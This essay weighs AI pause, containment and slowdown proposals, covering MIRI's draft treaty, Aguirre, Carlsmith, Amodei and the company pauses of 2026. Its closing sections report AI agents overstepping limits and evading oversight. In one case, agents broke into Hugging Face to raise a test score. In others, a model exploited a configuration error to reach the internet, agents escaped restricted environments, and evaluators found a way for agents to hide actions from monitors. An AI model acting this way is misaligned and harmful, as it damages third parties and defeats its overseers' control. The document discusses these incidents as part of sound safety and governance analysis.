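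MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also makes a case to people who are much less pessimistic. It argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for delay, since a few decades of work that halved the risk would be well worth the wait, but it is a poor argument for never building superintelligence. If the chance of success were 90 per cent, never building it would be better only if a future without superintelligence were worth more than nine-tenths as much as the best future with it.

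A ban would also be easier to agree on if governments shared this extreme pessimism. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone for a 95 per cent chance of great power. But they think the real odds are so bad that no leader who understood them would want to try.

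### Smarter people as a way out

The treaty text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is "of unlimited duration" (*Article XV*), yet Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that "non-upgraded" researchers with a hundred years to work would choose a plausible-sounding but wrong solution and kill everyone at the end of that time, which is hard to reconcile with the eighty-year figure.

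The two statements are consistent if the researchers change. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, proposes raising human intelligence, perhaps only "one or two steps beyond Einstein". Researchers that intelligent might notice their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence good enough to align an AI on the first attempt. Even if they failed, they might design better treaties and institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares do not guarantee that this would work, but in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same website, they call it the most promising of several routes that humanity should explore without AI.

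Others think the change would have to be much larger. According to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, making AI safely will probably require answers to philosophical problems that people alive today could not find in the few decades available. Its goal is to create many people with cognitive abilities seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally have an IQ that high, so probably nobody alive does.

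*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues briefly for enhancing human intelligence in general. The argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably reduce the risk. The first premise is doubtful, because less intelligent people might be unable to build superintelligence at all. It becomes more plausible if a ban is already in place and people need intelligence mainly to find a safe way to end it. Even then, some enhanced people might use their abilities to get around the ban.

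A critic may ask why an enhanced human would be more trustworthy than an AI, since nobody can read a person's goals from a brain scan either. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, whereas AIs differ enormously from people. This reply is reasonable for a small improvement on the cleverest people we know, but less reassuring at seven standard deviations, where we have no experience to go on.

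Enhancement also takes time. A child born with greater abilities would need at least twenty years to become a researcher, and the first attempts might not work. A five-year pause would be too short to help, so anyone relying on enhancement should want a ban that can last most of a century.

### Is superintelligence uncontrollable?

Yudkowsky and Soares can hope to lift the ban one day because they think alignment is possible, though unsolved and perhaps far beyond present researchers. Anyone who wants a permanent ban because of the danger must think that neither time nor better researchers would make superintelligence safe enough. Yampolskiy makes the best-known argument for this view, concluding that humanity can't remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence.

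Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake at once in the middle of the highway, or it might pull over at the first safe place. It might guess that the passenger wants a toilet and drive to the next rest stop. Or it might take the passenger to a gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would be good for him. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the less the passenger controls it. Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement gives people both control and safety, because people who control a superintelligence can give it contradictory or malicious orders, and if it overrules them, they are no longer in control.

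Yampolskiy also quotes another writer's proof that nobody can solve the problem for the whole world, because someone could copy a safe AI, remove its safety features and distribute the altered version, or build their own equally capable AI without any. He concludes that researchers can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that against existential dangers "there is no such thing as partial safety". He argues that enhancing people would not help because it would replace humanity with essentially a different species.

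These arguments don't show that disaster is likely. Yampolskiy grants that losing control to AI does not necessarily mean an existential risk. A superintelligence that gave humanity a good future would count as aligned in the sense used here, even if nobody could overrule it. The proof about copying shows that making one safe AI does not prevent someone else from making an unsafe one, unless somebody stops them. By that standard, a ban is also unsafe, because someone could break it.

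More generally, the lack of a guarantee does not show that success is improbable. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can prove that many particular programs will. Yampolskiy accepts that they can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. If the best design had a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, Yampolskiy would be right that it was not completely safe, but it would still have a 99 per cent chance of success.

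The better argument for his conclusion is that people would have to keep a superintelligence aligned for as long as it existed, through every change it made to itself. If the yearly chance of failure were one in 10,000, failure would become more likely than not after about 6,900 years and practically certain within 100,000. A small yearly risk that seems acceptable at launch could therefore destroy nearly all of a very long future.

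But background risk also accumulates in a world without superintelligence, so one has to compare the two rates. Suppose that the background risk is δ a year, and that an aligned superintelligence would replace it with a yearly chance of failure ε. Civilisation would last 1/δ years on average if people never built it, and 1/ε years if they built it and alignment succeeded at first. If every year is equally valuable and a failed launch is worth nothing, building is better when

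p/ε > 1/δ, or equivalently p > ε/δ.

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the failure rate is 0.01 per cent a year, building is better when the chance of a successful launch is above 10 per cent. If the two rates are equal, building is never better. The threshold is lower if a year of life with superintelligence would be more valuable than a year without it. The accumulation of small risks is therefore a strong objection to building only if living with an aligned superintelligence would be nearly as dangerous as living without one, or if the launch itself would probably fail.

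The yearly risk of failure might also fall. If a superintelligence helped people find its remaining faults, that risk could shrink fast enough for the total to stay small, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition for lasting survival. The total would not stay small if every upgrade brought a new chance of failure and the upgrades never stopped. Nobody knows which is more likely, so Yampolskiy's argument is a reason for caution but does not justify a confident decision never to build superintelligence.

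In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Christiano points out that a real proof that alignment is impossible would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI, because nobody wants an unaligned system.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty is more cautious than the book's title. It says that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The treaty, which four MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025, would stop progress toward superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI.

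Its main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Governments must prevent it |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Governments must prevent it |

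These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the maximum. The researchers would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. That many chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

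The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on some research. Better methods have been cutting the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for four years, sixteen chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years, and the limits would prevent little. The treaty would therefore restrict research on more capable or efficient general AI, on training methods that avoid monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. It would still allow work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

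The researchers judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to help create superintelligence. They warn that if developers train a model that can substantially automate AI research, governments will also have to control how people run it, which is much harder to check than training. Governments would then need a more intrusive treaty than the one the researchers drafted.

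### Whether a pessimist could ever agree to lift the ban

A shorter proposal, the Statement on Superintelligence, appeared in October 2025 with the support of tens of thousands of people. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. MIRI's researchers suggest more detailed conditions for lifting a prohibition, including a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

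A convinced pessimist could agree that the world had met such a condition without becoming much more hopeful. How much more hopeful she becomes depends on how much more likely the world would be to meet it if researchers had solved alignment than if they only thought they had. Suppose she gives a proposed method a 1 per cent chance of working. Evidence that is twice as likely for a sound method as for a flawed one raises that chance to only 2 per cent. Evidence that is ten times as likely raises it to 9 per cent, and evidence that is a thousand times as likely raises it to 91 per cent.

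Scientific consensus may be weak evidence by this measure. Yudkowsky expects ordinary researchers to choose a false solution, so their agreement on one should hardly reassure him. Governments might declare a broad consensus despite objections from people like him. If they instead insisted on convincing those people too, a few determined pessimists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Yampolskiy could not join a consensus that superintelligence was controllable without giving up his central claim.

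A record of success would be better evidence, but under the ban it would have to come mostly from weak systems. Researchers who expect the worst problems to appear only in stronger systems would not be convinced by years of good behaviour from weak ones. They might be convinced if a theory let people predict, before training, which goals a new kind of system would acquire, and the predictions kept coming true. Developers would then understand what they were making, and much of the original argument for the ban would no longer apply. The draft treaty would allow some of this work, since its technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations.

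Public support is the easiest condition to measure. In the polling that accompanied the Statement, 64 per cent agreed with its position and only 5 per cent favoured the status quo, so there is little support for lifting a ban at present. If opinion changed, a pessimist could accept that the condition had been met, but this would not show that a method was safe, because most people would have no way of judging that. The condition still makes sense because everyone would bear the risk and should have a say in taking it. Inspectors could also confirm that controls on misuse and a monitored project were in place. These measures would stop careless groups from ignoring a good method, but they would not make a bad method work.

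Enhanced researchers might satisfy Yudkowsky where ordinary ones would not. They could demonstrate their ability, for example by solving famous mathematical problems and publishing proofs that anyone with the training could check. Their solution to alignment might be much harder to check, so everyone else would have to trust them. Someone who blames the poor odds on the limits of human intelligence has good reason to trust them, but someone who thinks the problem is insoluble does not.

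Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to any amendment, so either could keep the limits in force after the other was ready to lift them. The two countries might also abandon the treaty before anyone had solved alignment. The researchers acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If a convinced pessimist expected a secret project to succeed within a year, saw no way to stop it and gave it a 1 per cent chance of being aligned, even she should prefer an open project that could finish first and had a 5 per cent chance of being aligned.

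## The case for allowing only limited AI

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep existing AI, but supporters of containment want to offer them more. They would forbid only the systems they think nobody could control, and would encourage developers to improve the rest.

### Aguirre's three properties

In 2023, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, first proposed closing "the Gate" to superhuman general AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) developed the proposal around three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of things, including tasks nobody trained it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

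A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert at only that task. Aguirre counts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as general but neither autonomous nor expert. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining autonomy, generality and expertise, because a system with all three can replace people outright and work on improving itself.

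His rules become stricter as a system gains more of the properties. In this table, a safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
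| Strong in all three | Authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limited risk of major harm, plus a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| Above the computing limits | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limits | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limits |

Aguirre would let developers build the dangerous combination, but only after they meet a standard that he thinks nobody can meet at present.

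Because such rules take years to pass, Aguirre would first change the law on liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, unless they could show that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe. This might discourage companies from taking risks that could bankrupt them. Liability would do little to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, and Aguirre agrees that it cannot replace regulation.

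The computing limits are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The second limit, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, exists because people cannot supervise something much faster than themselves. Aguirre compares such supervisors to a chief executive whose employees all work at a hundred times her speed.

Aguirre's training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty. When he proposed it, no developer had trained a model with that much computation. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the first model to exceed a tenth of it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. In 2023 Aguirre had used much lower limits as examples, 10²⁵ operations for training and 10¹⁶ operations a second for running. He argued then that people should stop near the existing level because nobody knew how much further they could safely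 go, and stopping would get harder. That argument was just as strong in 2025, but by then he had raised his training limit a hundredfold.

Computing is also an imperfect measure of ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing for the initial training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor. Aguirre's limit would count later training as well, along with any larger model that helped produce the training data, so a company could not evade it simply by training a small model on a large one's answers. Better methods are harder for the limit to address, as they are for MIRI's draft treaty. Aguirre accepts that governments may have to lower the limit over time.

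### What limited AI adds

Containment can be better than full relinquishment because it keeps some of the benefits of AI. Suppose the best future is worth 1, a future with misaligned superintelligence is worth 0, and a future with no advanced AI is worth 0.2. Building superintelligence is then better than relinquishment only if the chance of alignment is above 20 per cent. If limited AI would raise the value of a future without superintelligence to 0.4, that threshold rises to 40 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of alignment at 30 per cent should therefore prefer building superintelligence to giving up advanced AI entirely, but should prefer containment to both.

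Limited AI could double the value of that future by making each year twice as good, or by halving the background risk so that civilisation lasts twice as long on average. Detecting new diseases earlier might help reduce that risk. But AI could also increase the background risk. If it doubled that risk and improved nothing else, the future would be worth only 0.1, and people would be better off without limited AI.

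Containment has to limit who can obtain AI as well as what developers build. Aguirre points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today needs money and a team of chemists willing to break the law. A capable AI might replace the team. Developers can train it to refuse, but if they publish its weights, other people can remove that training fairly easily. Aguirre wants strict controls on which models developers may publish, and he wants regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. He would also put an AI with expertise in virology in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, so his three properties do not cover every danger.

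Containment can be a good choice even if the limits have a fair chance of failing. If contained AI had a chance c of destroying everything anyway, containment would be worth 0.4 × (1 − c). In the example, it would be better than full relinquishment if c were below 50 per cent, and better than building superintelligence with a 30 per cent chance of alignment if c were below 25 per cent.

Allowing limited AI matters much less to a longtermist who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth a thousandth of the best one. Doubling that value would raise the break-even chance only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

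### Other places to draw the line

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, would allow AI only if we can control it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He thinks it can provide almost everything people hope for from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and cheaper clean energy. He would treat AGI like a drug that regulators have not yet approved. Companies could profit from it once they had shown that they could control it, which would give them a reason to fund research on controlling it.

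Tegmark wants the proof to be numerical, as it is for nuclear reactors, where he puts the permitted risk of a meltdown below one in a million a year. An AI that met the same standard would pose a thousandth of a background risk of 0.1 per cent. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown because they understand how reactors fail, but nobody has a comparable theory for AGI. Tegmark also defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which leaves open how much of the AI they want would qualify.

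Eric Drexler, the nanotechnologist, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many specialised systems would together do what people expect of a single general one. One might search the medical literature, another design molecules and a third plan trials, with researchers deciding what to do with the results. Aguirre favours designs of this kind if the parts communicate in language that people can read and no opaque part is both very general and superhuman. He concedes that they may take more work to build and be less powerful than one huge model. This is a reason to limit computing, since companies would otherwise choose the huge model. He also concedes that connecting enough limited systems might produce a superhuman general one.

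The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building AI that is general and intelligent but has no agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Researchers could ask it how likely a drug was to work, then run the trial themselves. They could also use it to check an AI agent's planned actions and block any that seemed dangerous. That could make Scientist AI valuable even if the world failed to ban agents. Its main weakness is that people could supply the missing agency by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve a goal and writing a short program to carry out the answers.

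A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would instead limit what AI systems try to achieve. Every goal of a "restrained" system, whether an end or a means, can be fully achieved. A system can finish finding a cure for a cancer, but one told to maximise profit could always use more money and power. Restrained systems would therefore have less reason to take over the world. The proposal is also meant to prevent a perfectly obedient superintelligence from imposing one person's values on the whole future, a danger that alignment might make worse.

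A commenter asked whether someone could have one restrained system write a plan to maximise profit and another carry it out. Each task can be finished, but together they look very much like the unlimited goal. A deeper difficulty for pessimists is that developers would have to make sure a system acquired only modest goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers cannot choose a system's goals at all. Anyone who agrees with them should put more trust in limits on computing, which inspectors can apply without knowing a system's goals.

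### Whether usefulness and danger can be separated

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, thinks containment would remove most of the benefits along with the danger. In the discussion below Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Guy Raveh suggested speeding up tools like AlphaFold, which he credited with most of AI's contribution to science, while slowing down language models. Barnett replied that AlphaFold would do far less for human health than general agents that could take over many kinds of work. In his view, the usefulness and the danger of such agents are "intrinsically linked", because people worry about them for being so good at accelerating technology.

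His example is the MRI scanner. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have put scanners in hospitals, because scanners also required other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone would cure cancer or reverse ageing. Someone also has to develop, manufacture and distribute the treatments, and general agents could help with all of that.

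The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a milder claim in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He argued that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that can make and carry out plans, because this ability is useful for so many tasks, although some valuable tasks may not need it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he still counts restraint as one of three things that matter for developing AI safely, along with progress in safety and the evaluation of risks.

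Aguirre replies to this kind of objection that people can supply what the tools lack. The world already has biologists and physicists, he argues, and AI can make them much more productive without replacing them. He admits that cures for all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". He also cites economic models by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which automating parts of jobs raises wages up to a point, after which AI replaces workers entirely and wages collapse. If those models are right, the most capable AI might not be the most useful for people who live on their wages.

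Barnett's example supports part of this reply, since people eventually managed without AI to build the industries that MRI scanners required. He shows that limited AI would bring progress more slowly, which matters enormously to people who are already old or ill but much less to a longtermist.

Some benefits, though, may be impossible to separate from the danger, however slowly AI is developed. Aguirre includes superhuman advice and planning among the things people hope to gain from superhuman AI. He argues that if people could not judge the advice, the AI would in effect be telling them what to do. He and Barnett largely agree about the facts here, but Aguirre would give up the benefit.

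Aguirre also concedes that making a system much stronger in one of his three properties tends to strengthen the others. In particular, developers may find it hard to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do, but either change would make them less useful.

### The agents of 2026

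Developers have since gone some way towards combining the three properties. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes how some technology commentators declared in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived. They were reacting to updates that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complete complex tasks far more reliably and with much less supervision, and they saw it as a general system that could do almost any work done on a computer. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that AGI exists, but an agent of this kind meets Aguirre's description of strong autonomy, and probably of strong generality too. It is less clear whether it matches experts across a broad range of work.

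This supports Barnett on one important point, because the extra autonomy was much of what excited people about the updates. A version that stopped for approval at every step would be easier to supervise but less useful to customers. Still, programmers use these agents as tools, because they choose the project and can reject the result. Aguirre concedes that people might be able to manage autonomous, general AI at the level of human experts. He expects the real trouble to come when such systems design better ones, and programming is one of the skills they would need for that.

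In May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre was still arguing for purpose-built tools under human control. But governments that wanted to confine AI to such tools would now have to take popular products away from their users, and he warned in 2025 that it is extremely hard to withdraw a system once people have it. Governments could instead let people keep agents at about the present level and forbid anything much stronger, though some agents have already left the test environments where developers had put them. The most important rule would then be a ban on using the agents to develop their successors, and MIRI's researchers warned that this kind of use would be hard to check.

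## The case for slowing down while alignment research continues

Aguirre would keep AI below a fixed limit until countries agree to change it. Joe Carlsmith would let developers continue towards superintelligence, but only as fast as they could show that each new level of capability was safe enough. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), he argues that companies and governments should build the ability to stop AI development, use it when safety requires, and keep working on alignment throughout. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

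### Approval at every level

Carlsmith's basic argument is that alignment research takes time. If developers build dangerously capable AI before anyone knows how to make it safe, people lose control, and later research cannot help them. If someone admits this could happen but still opposes any slowdown, Carlsmith says, their plan for those scenarios is to die.

Carlsmith thinks the common picture of a slowdown is misleading. In that picture, researchers solve alignment during one long pause, and then the race resumes. Suppose a five-year pause lets researchers find a way to make human-expert-level AI safe. Their method might fail on a much more capable successor, and once the race had resumed, nobody would have to check whether it still worked.

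He would instead require approval at every level. A company that wanted to train a stronger system would first submit a safety case to a regulator. If the regulator approved it, the company would build the system, study it, and apply again before building the next one. An AI regulator could approve or reject systems without controlling any AI of its own, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without making any. Companies could go on competing and keep their methods secret from each other. Carlsmith expects this to work much less well between rival countries, which would fear foreign inspectors leaking their secrets.

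The regulator could adapt its standard to circumstances. For example, it might let a careful company take a riskier step than it would otherwise allow if an unapproved project was catching up. It would also have to consider how many steps remained, because small risks add up. Ten approvals that each carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe would together carry about an 18 per cent chance.

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Developers would first make a system of moderate ability safe enough to trust with the work. They would then run many copies of it to find out how to make the next system safe, and that system could do the same for its successor. With this approach, a year of delay might allow far more research than it does now. But the regulator could not simply shut AI down, because researchers would need capable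 models and a lot of computing power to run them.

### How much delay is worth having

Even if every country obeyed the rules, people would keep dying during a delay, and civilisation would remain exposed to other dangers. Carlsmith puts the background risk to civilisation at 0.1 per cent a year, rounding up from Toby Ord's estimate. He puts an individual's risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year, since about 60 million of 8 billion people die annually.

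Carlsmith calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of misalignment by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two risks one is weighing.

The required reduction is even smaller for a pessimist, because Binder's rule sets it at the yearly risk multiplied by the present chance of alignment. This table gives the reduction in percentage points a year. The last column uses Bostrom's higher figure for individuals, 2.5 per cent, which assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average.

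| Chance of alignment now | Civilisation, at 0.1% | Individuals, at 0.75% | Individuals, at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.68 | 2.25 |

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure is too high. Their figures differ partly because Carlsmith uses the current annual death rate, and the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, but it understates the deaths during a delay of several decades.

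The choice between Carlsmith's figure and Bostrom's matters a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today. Suppose the risk of misalignment is 30 per cent and research reduces it at a rate of 10 per cent a year, removing about three percentage points in the first year and less in each later year. Waiting about 34 years would give civilisation the best chance of reaching a good future. The wait that gives people now alive the best chance of reaching it is about 15 years on Carlsmith's figure and only 4 on Bostrom's.

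Carlsmith concludes that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, and potentially quite a bit more, especially for someone who gives future generations a lot of weight. He expects the first years to bring the largest gains, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. His main doubt is that the world might become more dangerous during the wait, for example if existing AI helped more people to make biological weapons, though better defences could make it safer. His conclusion also depends on how much each year of research reduces the risk from AI. He judges that the required reduction would be "quite easy to achieve", at least for some years, but offers no measurement to support this.

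The same arithmetic makes him wary of demanding proof of safety. Some advocates of restraint talk as if it were worthwhile even when the risk of misalignment is 1 per cent or less, or would lift it only after a formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus. Suppose research has reduced the risk to 0.5 per cent and another ten years would halve it. Waiting would reduce the risk from AI by 0.25 percentage points but add a full percentage point of risk from other causes, so insisting on more certainty would make a catastrophe more likely.

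This is a good objection to waiting for ever, but it applies only when the risk is already low and people have good grounds for the estimate. If the risk were 20 per cent, a regulator could demand far more evidence than developers can offer today and still avoid the mistake Carlsmith describes.

### Ten years, or one or two

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used to study monthly pauses, published a plan for a much longer delay in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act together. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen.

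In the plan, the two countries agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and several companies in several countries advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, wants AI companies to disclose everything except their models' weights so that outsiders can check their work. He told Axios, for *First look*, that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with him, list three uses for that time: solving alignment, distributing the benefits of AI and keeping a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

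On Carlsmith's figures, a ten-year delay is easy to justify if the aim is to protect civilisation's future. It adds about one percentage point of background risk, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of misalignment by more than that. If the aim is to benefit people alive today, the delay would have to cut that risk by up to about 7 points, because some 600 million people would die in those ten years at the present rate. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would still let the survivors have some of the benefits of AI without waiting. According to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average person's real wealth would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s despite severe limits on AI.

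The slowdown may also be hard to combine with the plan's aim of preventing concentrated power. The same reader argued that a government which believed superintelligence was coming, and was this dangerous, would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. If the American government took over the companies, it would gain that kind of power itself.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors and, since roughly the summer, had been advancing drastically faster. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents,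 trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, a year of delay improves safety more now than it would have in 2023. That is another reason to ask how fast the risk is falling before choosing when to stop.

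Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

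In a sequel at the end of November, Amodei moved closer to Carlsmith's model of repeated approval. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the laws he wants. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and again before releasing it. Officials could block either step if the model's safeguards did not match its abilities. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.

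But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that developers could not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei had not explained why he believed developers could build AI safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he was wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei's answer would show whether he mainly objects to a unilateral pause or to any pause.

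### What companies have tried

A single company can slow down without waiting for a law. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", in which a company slows down while it is still ahead, and dropping out of the race, in which it stops even though it will fall behind. A company burning its lead has only until its rivals catch up. If it drops out, it can take as long as it likes, but its rivals will continue without it.

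Anthropic once promised to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, which could have meant dropping out of the AI race. It removed that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. According to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new policy might permit only a short delay even in an emergency.

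Later in the year, incidents led Anthropic and OpenAI to stop some of their work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. At the end of that month, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks and had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

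OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of all its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, as ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

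This was conditional restraint on a small scale. OpenAI stopped after a failure and resumed only after looking for further failures and repairing those it found. However, it set the conditions itself and decided for itself that it had met them. Its tests also concerned agents' ability to escape, which is easier to fix than a tendency to try. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since closed all such gaps in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

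In November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without a preceding incident. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, from November to January. He would postpone it again if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, while small-scale research on new models continued. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, and it paused the general release of new frontier models.

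Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But by Carlsmith's arithmetic, a six-week delay to superintelligence would be worthwhile even for people alive today if it cut the risk of misalignment by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay achieved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had also disclosed one to investors and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released new models in September and again in November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Evaluators with full access could settle such questions,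 but thezvi says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them quite the access it promised.

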